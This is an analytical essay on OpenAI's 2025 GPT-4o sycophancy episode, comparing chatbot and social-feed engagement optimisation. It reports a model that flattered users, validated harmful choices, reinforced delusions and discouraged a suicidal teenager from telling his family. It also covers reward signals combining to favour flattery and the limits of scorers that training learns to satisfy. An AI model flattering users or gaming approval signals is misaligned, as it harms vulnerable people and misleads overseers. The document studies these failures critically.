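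Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.8. On the thumbs signal, which the developers give a weight of 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.2 and the flattering one 0.6. A second, separate change adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's total.

| Changes included | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.80 |
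| Thumbs signal only | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| Second change only | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Both | 1.06 | **1.08** |

With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one, so a team that tested the changes one at a time would approve both. Training on the combination would then favour flattery. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, so it still had a chance to catch the problem.

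The combined model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which check a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. Staff then A/B tested a handful of candidates on small groups of users, and a version they called HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI says it judges such A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It had also trained the model on the thumbs ratings. A model that has learned to get more thumbs-ups by flattering people will do well in a test that counts them, so the test could confirm that the training had worked but was badly suited to showing whether it had gone wrong. YouTube's tests of watch time had a similar weakness.

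The Model Behavior team, who look after ChatGPT's tone and try out each version by hand in what the company calls a "vibe check", noticed the fault. A member of the team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. However, three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both could be true if the team used the word among themselves but not in the formal review. If the employees are right, OpenAI's public account makes the warning sound vaguer than it was.

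OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so nobody could back up the warning with a number. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI did have researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's stated approach.

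According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the Financial Times reported two weeks before the update that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. More time might not have helped much, because the company was not planning to test for flattery, which harms the user. Its safety evaluations mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might do with the model.

Managers therefore had to choose between good figures and the testers' impressions, and released the model because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call". As at Facebook, managers gave more weight to a metric that rewarded the fault than to the staff who had noticed it.

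### Three days in public

Users started complaining immediately. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the chatbot reassured people even when they told it they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. A former OpenAI chief executive was among those who warned about the flattery, according to VentureBeat (2025).

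Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Friday that the update improved the model's intelligence and personality. On Sunday he wrote that the last couple of updates had made it "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before every conversation, and on Monday they began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

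Like misleading thumbnails on YouTube, the fault was easy to demonstrate, because anybody could type in a terrible idea and post a screenshot of the answer. So within three days it had passed through four of the five stages of detection. OpenAI's staff had noticed it, outsiders had demonstrated it, the chief executive had publicly acknowledged it and the company was correcting it. Measurement came last, and neither of OpenAI's two explanations, on 29 April and 2 May, includes a figure for how sycophantic the April version was.

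The people who tried HH in the A/B test liked it, but the public reaction was hostile. This may be because, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries write, OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it. An A/B test counts everyone's reactions equally, whereas a few thousand people who know a lot about AI and enjoy mocking it can start a scandal on X. The average user may have liked the April version until OpenAI withdrew it, much as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic replies. If so, a minority who found the flattery ridiculous protected ordinary users.

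### The version that OpenAI put back

OpenAI restored a version called GG, which it had released in late March. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the statement OpenAI published just after the rollback, describes GG as having "more balanced behavior". But Altman had blamed "the last couple of" updates, and GG was the one before April's.

Users' complaints support him. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* dates the change to an update on 27 March and mentions Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes in which users complained that the chatbot was relentlessly chipper and wouldn't push back on their worst ideas. That month a user said ChatGPT had gone from neutral and cold to talking like "a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids", according to CTV News. On 18 April another called it "the biggest suckup I've ever met", in a post quoted by Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About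 to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman*. Ars Technica published an article about the problem, which Creative Collaboration reposted as *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025) on 21 April, four days before OpenAI finished releasing the worse version.

OpenAI had a reason to stop at GG, which was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. Rolling back further would have given up those gains, because a company that releases one model for everything can't easily undo a change in the model's personality and keep the other improvements.

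OpenAI tried to fix GG's personality with the system prompt. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o, explains that system prompts are easy to change but have less effect on a model than further training. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, had similarly argued during the scandal that once developers have trained a model to be sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights and they can't simply switch it off (The Decoder, 2025).

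The system card also contains the first figures that OpenAI published on the problem. OpenAI gave the models conversations like those people have with ChatGPT and scored their answers for sycophancy. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the default version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

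GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August, 19 weeks after the release of the March version and 14 weeks after the rollback. Some users were furious because they found the new model cold, and OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but more than 20,000 people had signed petitions about its removal, The Decoder reports. Altman said that some users loved the model and that it "was causing some users harm".

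### Users in crisis, and the measure of success

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

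These cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes such a crisis, because reporters found them by looking for them and some of these people might have become ill anyway. It is also hard to attribute the crises to a particular version. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. The March version came out on the 27th, so many of those people were probably using an earlier one.

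The emails still help date the problem, because they alerted OpenAI's leadership to it about a month before the April scandal. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that they put the new behaviour "on our radar". OpenAI could not tell how common it was, because its misuse investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

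OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. These figures count users who showed such signs, whether or not ChatGPT caused them. Mental health professionals told the Times that the group at risk might be much larger, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

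Percentages this small are almost invisible in an A/B test. In a test with 10,000 participants, about seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about 15 would show heightened attachment. If a flattering update persuaded all 15 to come back every day instead of every other day, the average daily return rate would rise by 0.075 percentage points, which nobody would notice. HH's better return rate must therefore have come mainly from ordinary users. OpenAI made its estimates after it had introduced a less flattering model, so the shares could have been higher in the spring, but probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

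On 21 March 2025, six days before the release of the March version, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warned that effects on a small group of heavy users "may not be noticeable when averaging overall platform trends". It described two studies carried out with the MIT Media Lab, an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions and a four-week randomized trial with nearly 1,000 people. Emotional conversations made up a large part of usage only for this small group. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes, although the researchers could not tell whether heavy use was the cause. The trial also found that a more engaging voice did no more harm than a neutral one.

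According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, brought in an audience measurement company in early 2023, and some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. A spokeswoman defended the measure, saying that people come back to something useful. That is often true, but use can also rise because a product is getting harder to leave, as in the two-selves model.

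Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on RLHF, thinks critics read too much into this. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), which he wrote a few days after the rollback, argues that the episode was a training and evaluation error that many people mistook for malice. Lambert had talked to leading staff who train model behaviour at several companies, and he writes that increasing user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". He also points out that OpenAI tracked a very large number of signals before a release, and that researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling.

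Lambert is probably right about the people who train the models, but the Times describes a later step in which managers choose between finished candidates partly by whether people come back. Choosing models by return rate optimizes for it, although more weakly than training on it would, and nobody needs to intend harm. In October 2025, after GPT-5 had made ChatGPT less flattering, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, and he linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

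### What three years of Reddit posts could have shown

Jessica Dai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether outsiders could have noticed the change. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025.

They first used software to find topics without specifying them in advance. The software turned each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder found 128 recurring features, up to four per post. A language model then described each feature in words and labelled the posts. The researchers removed generic features and some others, such as those about image generation, leaving 86.

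For each feature, they calculated the share of each day's posts that mentioned it and fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major releases:

$$\lambda(t)=\beta_0+\sum_{j}\gamma_j\max(0,\;t-\tau_j)$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the share of posts on day $t$, $\beta_0$ is the starting level, $\tau_j$ is the date of release $j$, and $\gamma_j$ is the change in slope at that release. The researchers refitted the line to 100 random resamples of the posts and kept only the slope changes that appeared in at least half of the resamples.

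Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to rise on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Therapy posts rose from 0.7% of the forum in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Attachment posts rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Surprisingly few posts belonged to both topics, only 364 out of more than 2,200 about therapy and more than 2,900 about attachment.

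The date of the bend is approximate because the line could bend only at a release. A change that began in early June would still have been dated to 13 May. OpenAI had also introduced ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024. Dai and colleagues don't claim that GPT-4o caused the increase, but they find it striking that so many emotional topics began to rise around then.

They then tested whether someone could have raised the alarm at the time, using a monitoring method they call PuLSE. It starts with features learned from the forum's first 16 weeks. Every day it checks how well those features still describe new posts, and it learns new ones when the fit gets too poor, which happened three times in about three years. It also watches chosen topics. If $s_0$ is a topic's past share of posts and $s_t$ its current share, the method assumes that

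$$s_t\le 1.05\,s_0$$

and sends an alert when the evidence against this becomes strong enough. An ordinary statistical test would not work here, because somebody who repeats it every day will eventually get a false alarm by chance. PuLSE uses tests designed for continuous checking, which in this case keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm about the watched topics to 10%, however long the monitoring goes on.

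The earliest alert about therapy would have come on 29 October 2024, five and a half months after the release of GPT-4o and almost six months before the April update.

The result depends on hindsight. Dai and colleagues wrote their study after therapy and attachment had become notorious, and they chose therapy by hand as the topic to watch. Somebody in 2024 would have had to pick it from a list of 64 features. They could have watched many features at once, since correcting for this usually delayed the alerts by only a few weeks, but then they would have had to decide which alerts mattered. An alert about posts thanking ChatGPT would have come at about the same time, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have considered it important. The method never raised an alert about therapy when it used the features learned in early 2023.

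The forum is also a poor sample of ChatGPT's users. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people post about what seems new or upsetting to them rather than what they do most. On a typical day, only 107 posts on the forum met the study's criteria, so 3% is about three posts. A separate study by OpenAI's economists found that companionship and social or emotional matters made up only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. However, about half of each day's posts on the forum were by people who had never posted there before, so a handful of enthusiasts did not write most of them.

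A larger problem is that an alert would have shown only that more people were talking about therapy, and many of them were pleased. Of the posts about therapy but not attachment, 20% were also stories about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Many people cannot afford a therapist, and some of them were probably better off with ChatGPT. Someone at OpenAI who received the alert in October 2024 could reasonably have taken it as good news. To learn otherwise, they would have had to read the conversations or follow the users over time. So the method might have shortened the delay before anyone noticed, but measuring the harm would have taken another study.

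Forum users became angry when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. In the week after the release of GPT-5, 1,332 posts complained about the new model, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. At least 30.5% of these complaints involved emotional engagement. A company that relied on complaints would have concluded that removing GPT-4o was a mistake rather than a correction.

### Who knew what, and when

An appendix on what OpenAI and the public seem to have known somewhat weakens Dai and colleagues' main claim, that their alert would have come months before either seemed aware of the psychological effects. The system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, already had a section of about 300 words on emotional reliance, with examples of users who seemed to be forming a bond with the model. The Washington Post article on chatbots and therapy that the appendix cites is dated 25 October 2024, four days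 before the alert. In 2024, though, nobody outside OpenAI had a measurement of how fast the behaviour was growing. According to the appendix, the first report of psychosis brought on by ChatGPT came from Rolling Stone in May 2025.

OpenAI's leaders have given different accounts of when they became aware of the problem. In August 2025 Altman wrote that the company had been closely tracking this kind of use "for the past year or so", which would mean since about the time of the system card. Kwon described the emails of March 2025 as a sign of behaviour the company had not seen before. Altman may have meant emotional attachment, though, and Kwon delusions. Employees had worried about the general danger much earlier. In 2020, when an app called Replika was using OpenAI's technology to create AI companions, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology answered questions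 about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

The table compares the April and March versions, with lags counted from each release.

| Stage | April version (25 April 2025) | March version (27 March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Before release by testers, and within about a day by users | Within days, by users |
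| Measured | No figure in OpenAI's two accounts | 7 August 2025, in the GPT-5 system card: 19 weeks |
| Corrected | First fix after 2 days, rollback from day 3 | New system prompt after about a month. Replaced as the default after 19 weeks and gone from ChatGPT after 10½ months |
| Shown by outsiders | Within 2 days | Flattery: under 4 weeks. Harm to users: **disputed**, with individual cases but no controlled study of this version |
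| Widely accepted | Within a week | Flattery: a month, when Altman conceded it. Harm to users: **not settled**, with lawsuits pending |

Users noticed the fault in both versions within days, so slow detection does not explain why one lasted for months. The April version was embarrassing, and OpenAI lost little by withdrawing it. Withdrawing the March version as well would have meant losing its improvements in coding and mathematics, and people had less reason to demand this once the worst behaviour had gone. The restored March version was still too agreeable, but it could seem balanced after one that had praised soggy cereal. The 2022 reply predicted that companies would fix visible faults until only hidden ones remained, but OpenAI left the March version in place even though its fault was visible and the company had publicly admitted it.

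### What OpenAI tests for now

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems with behaviour or personality, even when A/B results look good. Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wondered in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what such tests would have shown if the company had run them earlier.

OpenAI's tests have since become much better. For GPT-5, it also used the sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, which makes a drop in the score less informative. If the scorer misses a subtle kind of flattery, training removes only the kinds it recognizes, and the model still gets a good score. The measurements on real traffic are better evidence, though OpenAI has not said whether it used the same scorer for them.

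In October 2025 the company announced that it would also test future models for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, which it already tested for. It created the new test conversations for an update of GPT-5 on 3 October, and OpenAI confirms in the system card for GPT-5.1 that both tests have become part of its safety review before a release. The tests use conversations that the company chose because models tend to handle them badly:

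| Share of responses that met OpenAI's standards | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis, mania or delusions | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The August model had cut sycophancy by about 70%, but on the new test it still mishandled nearly three-quarters of the hardest conversations about delusions and mania. OpenAI had published no such test when it released the model. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. So a large part of the problem remained after OpenAI had corrected the flattery, and it could be measured only once somebody wrote a test for it.

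These are OpenAI's own requirements, and it can change them. But some evidence suggests that it now catches faults without a scandal. In June 2025 it withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a smaller model, within a week of its release because automated monitoring had found more content that might break its rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also record a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as clickbait-like lines telling users that they would never believe what came next. OpenAI has not explained how the model learned this style, but a reply that withholds something gives people a reason to send another message.

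Regulators have started asking about flattery too. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). The subpoenas cover user retention and name "model sycophancy", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI遭多州传票围剿，AI怎么说话都要查* (2026). In October eight other states sued, alleging that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026, originally reported by Platformer). OpenAI says it has built protections that many other AI products lack. No court has ruled on the states' claims, but the subpoenas could bring out internal records from 2024 and early 2025, including any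 that show when OpenAI's staff first measured how GPT-4o affected its heaviest users.

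## Where the comparison between feeds and chatbots holds and where it fails

OpenAI began withdrawing its April 2025 update after three days, while Facebook took about three years and eight months to stop rewarding posts for angry-face reactions. Part of that gap comes from lasting differences between chatbots and feeds, and part from publicity and money, which vary from case to case. Several of these differences speed up one stage of detection but slow down another.

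### Who gives the feedback

Feeds learn mostly from what users do, and a company that wants another measure has to collect it separately, as YouTube did with its star ratings. Chatbot developers usually have feedback from paid raters and AI graders as well as users. When these sources conflict, the developer gets a warning. For example, the chatbot Meta trained on users' heart reactions earned more hearts but scored lower on a separate measure of helpfulness. With a feed trained only on clicks, the company would have seen only a gain.

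Collecting feedback from several sources shortens the time it takes to measure exploitation, provided that the sources fail in different ways and somebody acts when they disagree. Before OpenAI's April release, testers had doubts about the model but users' votes favored it, and managers went with the votes.

The advantage shrinks as developers rely more on users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, points out that ChatGPT's default setting lets the company train on people's conversations. A developer can do this without training on approval, by using the conversations simply as examples of how people talk. But a company that also records thumbs-ups and return visits has the data it needs to train a chatbot much as YouTube trains its recommendations.

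### Whether anyone can check the answer

A programmer who accepts bad code finds out when the program breaks, and the company behind the code editor Cursor can check its own records to see whether users kept its model's edits. Feeds have no equivalent, because there is no test for whether an evening of scrolling was well spent. For tasks that have a test, people will probably notice, measure and correct chatbots' exploitation of human feedback sooner than they would with feeds.

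The Florida Attorney General lists lawyers who relied on ChatGPT and cited cases that did not exist, including one fined $10,000 in California and another who had to pay $5,000 in New York. These inventions are probably plain errors rather than a trick the model learned from feedback, but they show how soon sceptical readers notice a fault when they can look up the answer. Noticing a fault may do little to stop it, however. Mark Klingensmith, a Florida appeals judge, raised the problem in 2024 and later said that such filings in his court had increased.

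People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Many of their questions have right answers, but a pupil who is still learning a subject is badly placed to spot a wrong one. Other questions, such as whether someone was right to stop speaking to their sister, have no answer to look up. On those questions, chatbots are as hard to check as feeds, so a company that fixes coding hacks within days may overestimate how soon it would notice flattery.

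### Private conversations

Researchers could see outrage spreading on Facebook because much of it was on public pages. Most of what a chatbot writes reaches one person, so outsiders depend on users to share their conversations. If one affected user in 100,000 posts a screenshot, a fault that reaches 80 million people will produce about 800 screenshots, but one that reaches 80,000 will produce fewer than one on average. The real sharing rate for harmful flattery is probably lower, because people who believe the chatbot don't think anything is wrong.

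The evidence in Florida's case is of this kind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs of Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter who came to believe he had broken modern cryptography. Adler found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 conversations and found "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Neither analysis measures how common harmful flattery is. Adler studied Brooks's logs because Brooks had suffered a delusion. Even a helpful assistant would say "yes" far more often than "no", since most requests are reasonable.

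Privacy thus delays outside proof of harm. But outsiders can document a chatbot's behaviour more easily than a feed's, because anybody can type in a question. Cheng and colleagues sent prompts to the models they tested, while auditors of YouTube needed bots with believable viewing histories or volunteers willing to install tracking software.

That advantage may not last. Since 2024 ChatGPT has had a memory feature that draws on a person's past conversations, and the Florida Attorney General notes that it was on by default. A researcher's new account, with no past conversations, may get different answers from those a lonely user gets after a year of nightly talks. OpenAI has conceded that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The more a chatbot adapts to each user, the more its auditors will face the problems that auditors had with YouTube.

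### Writing text instead of choosing it

When Facebook rewarded outrage, publishers and political parties saw the effect in their own figures, and some of them complained to the company. A chatbot writes its own text, so there are no publishers to notice that the incentives have changed. Nobody has to devise the exploit, either. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, training alone was enough to produce harmful advice for the 2% of users who rewarded it. For both reasons, people will take longer to notice exploitation by chatbots.

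Responsibility is much clearer for chatbots than for feeds. In the 2026 trial of Meta and YouTube, Kaley's lawyers had to attack the platforms' design because Section 230 shielded the companies from liability for users' posts. No other user writes ChatGPT's answers, so the states can quote them as the company's own product. Courts may still give chatbots some protection, but the plaintiffs don't have to separate the design from the content. That should shorten the time before the problem is widely accepted.

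The harm from chatbots should also be easier to measure, because flattery mostly affects the person who receives it, while feeds have spillovers that ordinary trials miss. Flattery can still affect others, as when a user refuses to apologize to someone. The four-week trial of ChatGPT that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab appeared in March 2025, two years and four months after the chatbot's launch. Facebook began ranking by engagement in 2009, according to Brady and Finkel's *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, and academics began their large trials of its effect on political attitudes 11 years later.

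### What advance warning changed

Researchers had named sycophancy and built a test for it by the end of 2022, before hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. Facebook's staff had no such head start, and took about two years to measure what the feed was promoting by giving weight to angry-face reactions when ranking posts.

The early work on sycophancy helped people describe what went wrong with OpenAI's April 2025 update. Within days, users, journalists and the company's chief executive were all calling it sycophantic. But the work did not lead OpenAI to test for sycophancy before the release.

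Comparing sycophancy with delusions, a problem for which OpenAI had no test ready, gives a rough idea of how much time the warning about sycophancy saved. The sycophancy scandal broke in late April 2025, and OpenAI published its first figures in August, a little over three months later. The first press report of psychosis linked to ChatGPT came in May 2025, and OpenAI published test results on delusions in October, about five months later. So a head start of more than two years seems to have saved around two months. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the April scandal probably hurried the work on delusions as well. Still, OpenAI built tests quickly once it was under pressure, which suggests that a lack of motive had held it back more than a lack of tools.

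Naming a problem early doesn't guarantee that people will agree about its cause either. The Florida Attorney General describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025 to manipulate users into longer conversations. The date is wrong, since researchers had measured the behaviour three years earlier, and OpenAI attributes the sycophancy of its April update to an accident in how several reward signals combined. Like the Attorney General, the security expert Bruce Schneier holds companies responsible. He argues in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that they decide to make chatbots sycophantic and that nothing about generative AI makes them so.

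He is right that companies have a choice, because OpenAI cut sycophancy sharply with GPT-5 once it tried. But Cheng and colleagues found flattery in all 11 models they tested, from several competing developers, which fits better with the view that training tends to produce flattery unless somebody works against it. Which explanation people accept matters for the last stage of detection. They could recognize that chatbots flatter and blame greedy executives, without ever accepting the 2022 forecast's larger point that training on human approval tends to go wrong.

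### How chatbot companies make money

A subscription gives a company less reason to prolong conversations than advertising does, because a subscriber's longer conversations add computing costs but no revenue. As an invented example, suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $5 to serve. If a less flattering version of the chatbot cuts the time this person spends with it by a fifth, the cost falls to $4 and the company gains a dollar, as long as the person doesn't cancel. Now suppose a free user brings in $3 of advertising revenue and costs $1 to serve. The same change cuts the revenue to $2.40 and the cost to 80 cents, so the company loses 40 cents.

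Subscriptions don't remove the incentive to keep users engaged. Florida alleges that flattery draws people into longer conversations, which give OpenAI more training data and help it sell higher-priced plans. Its example is Brooks, who bought a subscription after ChatGPT told him he would need one to develop his theory. That is one customer's story, and it doesn't show that OpenAI planned the sale. Return visits also matter to a subscription business, and OpenAI was using them to choose between versions of ChatGPT before it had any advertising.

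Advertising came to chatbots in 2026. Brady and Finkel, who study political conflict at Northwestern University, report that OpenAI announced a test in January and was showing ads to hundreds of millions of free users by February. Within six weeks it had more than 600 advertisers and was earning at a rate of over $100 million a year. By June, Google had told advertisers it planned to bring ads to its Gemini chatbot that year, and Meta was using people's conversations with its assistant to target ads elsewhere.

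Brady and Finkel think OpenAI's promise that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" misses the danger that a company that needs attention will gradually design for it. Facebook's history supports them, since managers there judged a fix for outrage by its effect on the engagement metric. Nobody has yet shown that advertising has changed how ChatGPT answers. If it does, the main effect will be to slow the correction of problems, because fixing them will cost money.

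Brady and Finkel describe a growing group of researchers and commentators who think the comparison is overdrawn, because chatbots draw users towards expert consensus and moderate views whereas feeds reward fringe voices. Experiments support part of this argument, as chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories. But the researchers built those chatbots to challenge users with evidence, so the results show that a chatbot can do this without showing that a company competing for attention would choose to sell one that does.

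Brady and Finkel answer the objection that chatbots are conversational tools and not social networks by arguing that the business model matters and the technology doesn't. They point out that broadcast television relied on advertising too. That example weakens their case a little, because a television network had to show everyone the same programme and could not adjust it to keep one viewer from leaving. Advertising does more harm when a system can also learn what keeps each person's attention, and chatbots can do that as well as feeds can.

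Someone who leaves Facebook leaves their friends behind, while a ChatGPT user can open a rival's chatbot in a minute, and the states put ChatGPT's share of the American market at nearly half. Competition should therefore make chatbot companies quick to fix faults that users dislike, but it gives them little reason to fix the ones users enjoy. When GPT-5 turned out less flattering, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT worried that it was failing to connect with people.

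### Who gets to look inside

Outsiders learned the details of Facebook's ranking from a leak, 12 years after the company began to rank by engagement. AI companies have started to give a few outsiders access voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

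Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

The arrangement has already produced a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors. METR could disclose this and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than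 Facebook's critics knew before 2021. But an outside demonstration needs evidence that others can check, and readers of this report have to take much of the evidence on trust.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They take no payment, and OpenAI must approve each of them. They cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask them to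 redact other private information. They will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and an unredacted version of their report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo's six staff have four months, and they can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently (terms quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments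 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Assessors' lack of access to Slack matters a good deal for finding the kinds of exploits in this history. The best early evidence at Facebook was in employees' posts to each other, and OpenAI's testers reportedly had a Slack channel about the April model's sycophancy. An assessor working under the November terms would have had a hard time finding that channel.

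The assessments at OpenAI also focus on whether models misbehave during training and internal use, and METR's first report from Anthropic was about the pace of research. None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to find out whether ChatGPT makes its users dependent, although Transluce may learn whether OpenAI's tests would catch a manipulative model. Embedded assessors could greatly shorten the wait for outside proof, but so far companies have mostly invited them to look for other problems.

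### How soon the states sued

State attorneys general have moved much sooner against chatbots than they did against social media. In December 2025 a bipartisan group wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to demand better safeguards (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025). Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. On 12 June New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states, asking about sycophancy and advertising (eWeek, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Eight more states sued on 14 October.

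The table counts from 2009 for Facebook's engagement ranking and from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

| Step | Facebook | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders see internal records | 2021, through a leak: 12 years | October 2026, when METR's staff started at Anthropic: just under 4 years |
| Many states investigate together | 2021: 12 years | June 2026: about 3½ years |
| States sue | 2023, with 42 attorneys general: 14 years | June 2026 (Florida) and October 2026 (eight states): 3½ to 4 years |
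| A settlement with most states changes the product | August 2026: 17 years | Not yet |

Counting from 2009 somewhat overstates how much sooner lawsuits came for chatbots than for feeds, because the states sued Meta mainly over children's compulsive use, which probably became a problem well after that year. The states sued Meta about two years after the 2021 leak, while Florida sued 13 months after the ChatGPT scandal of April 2025.

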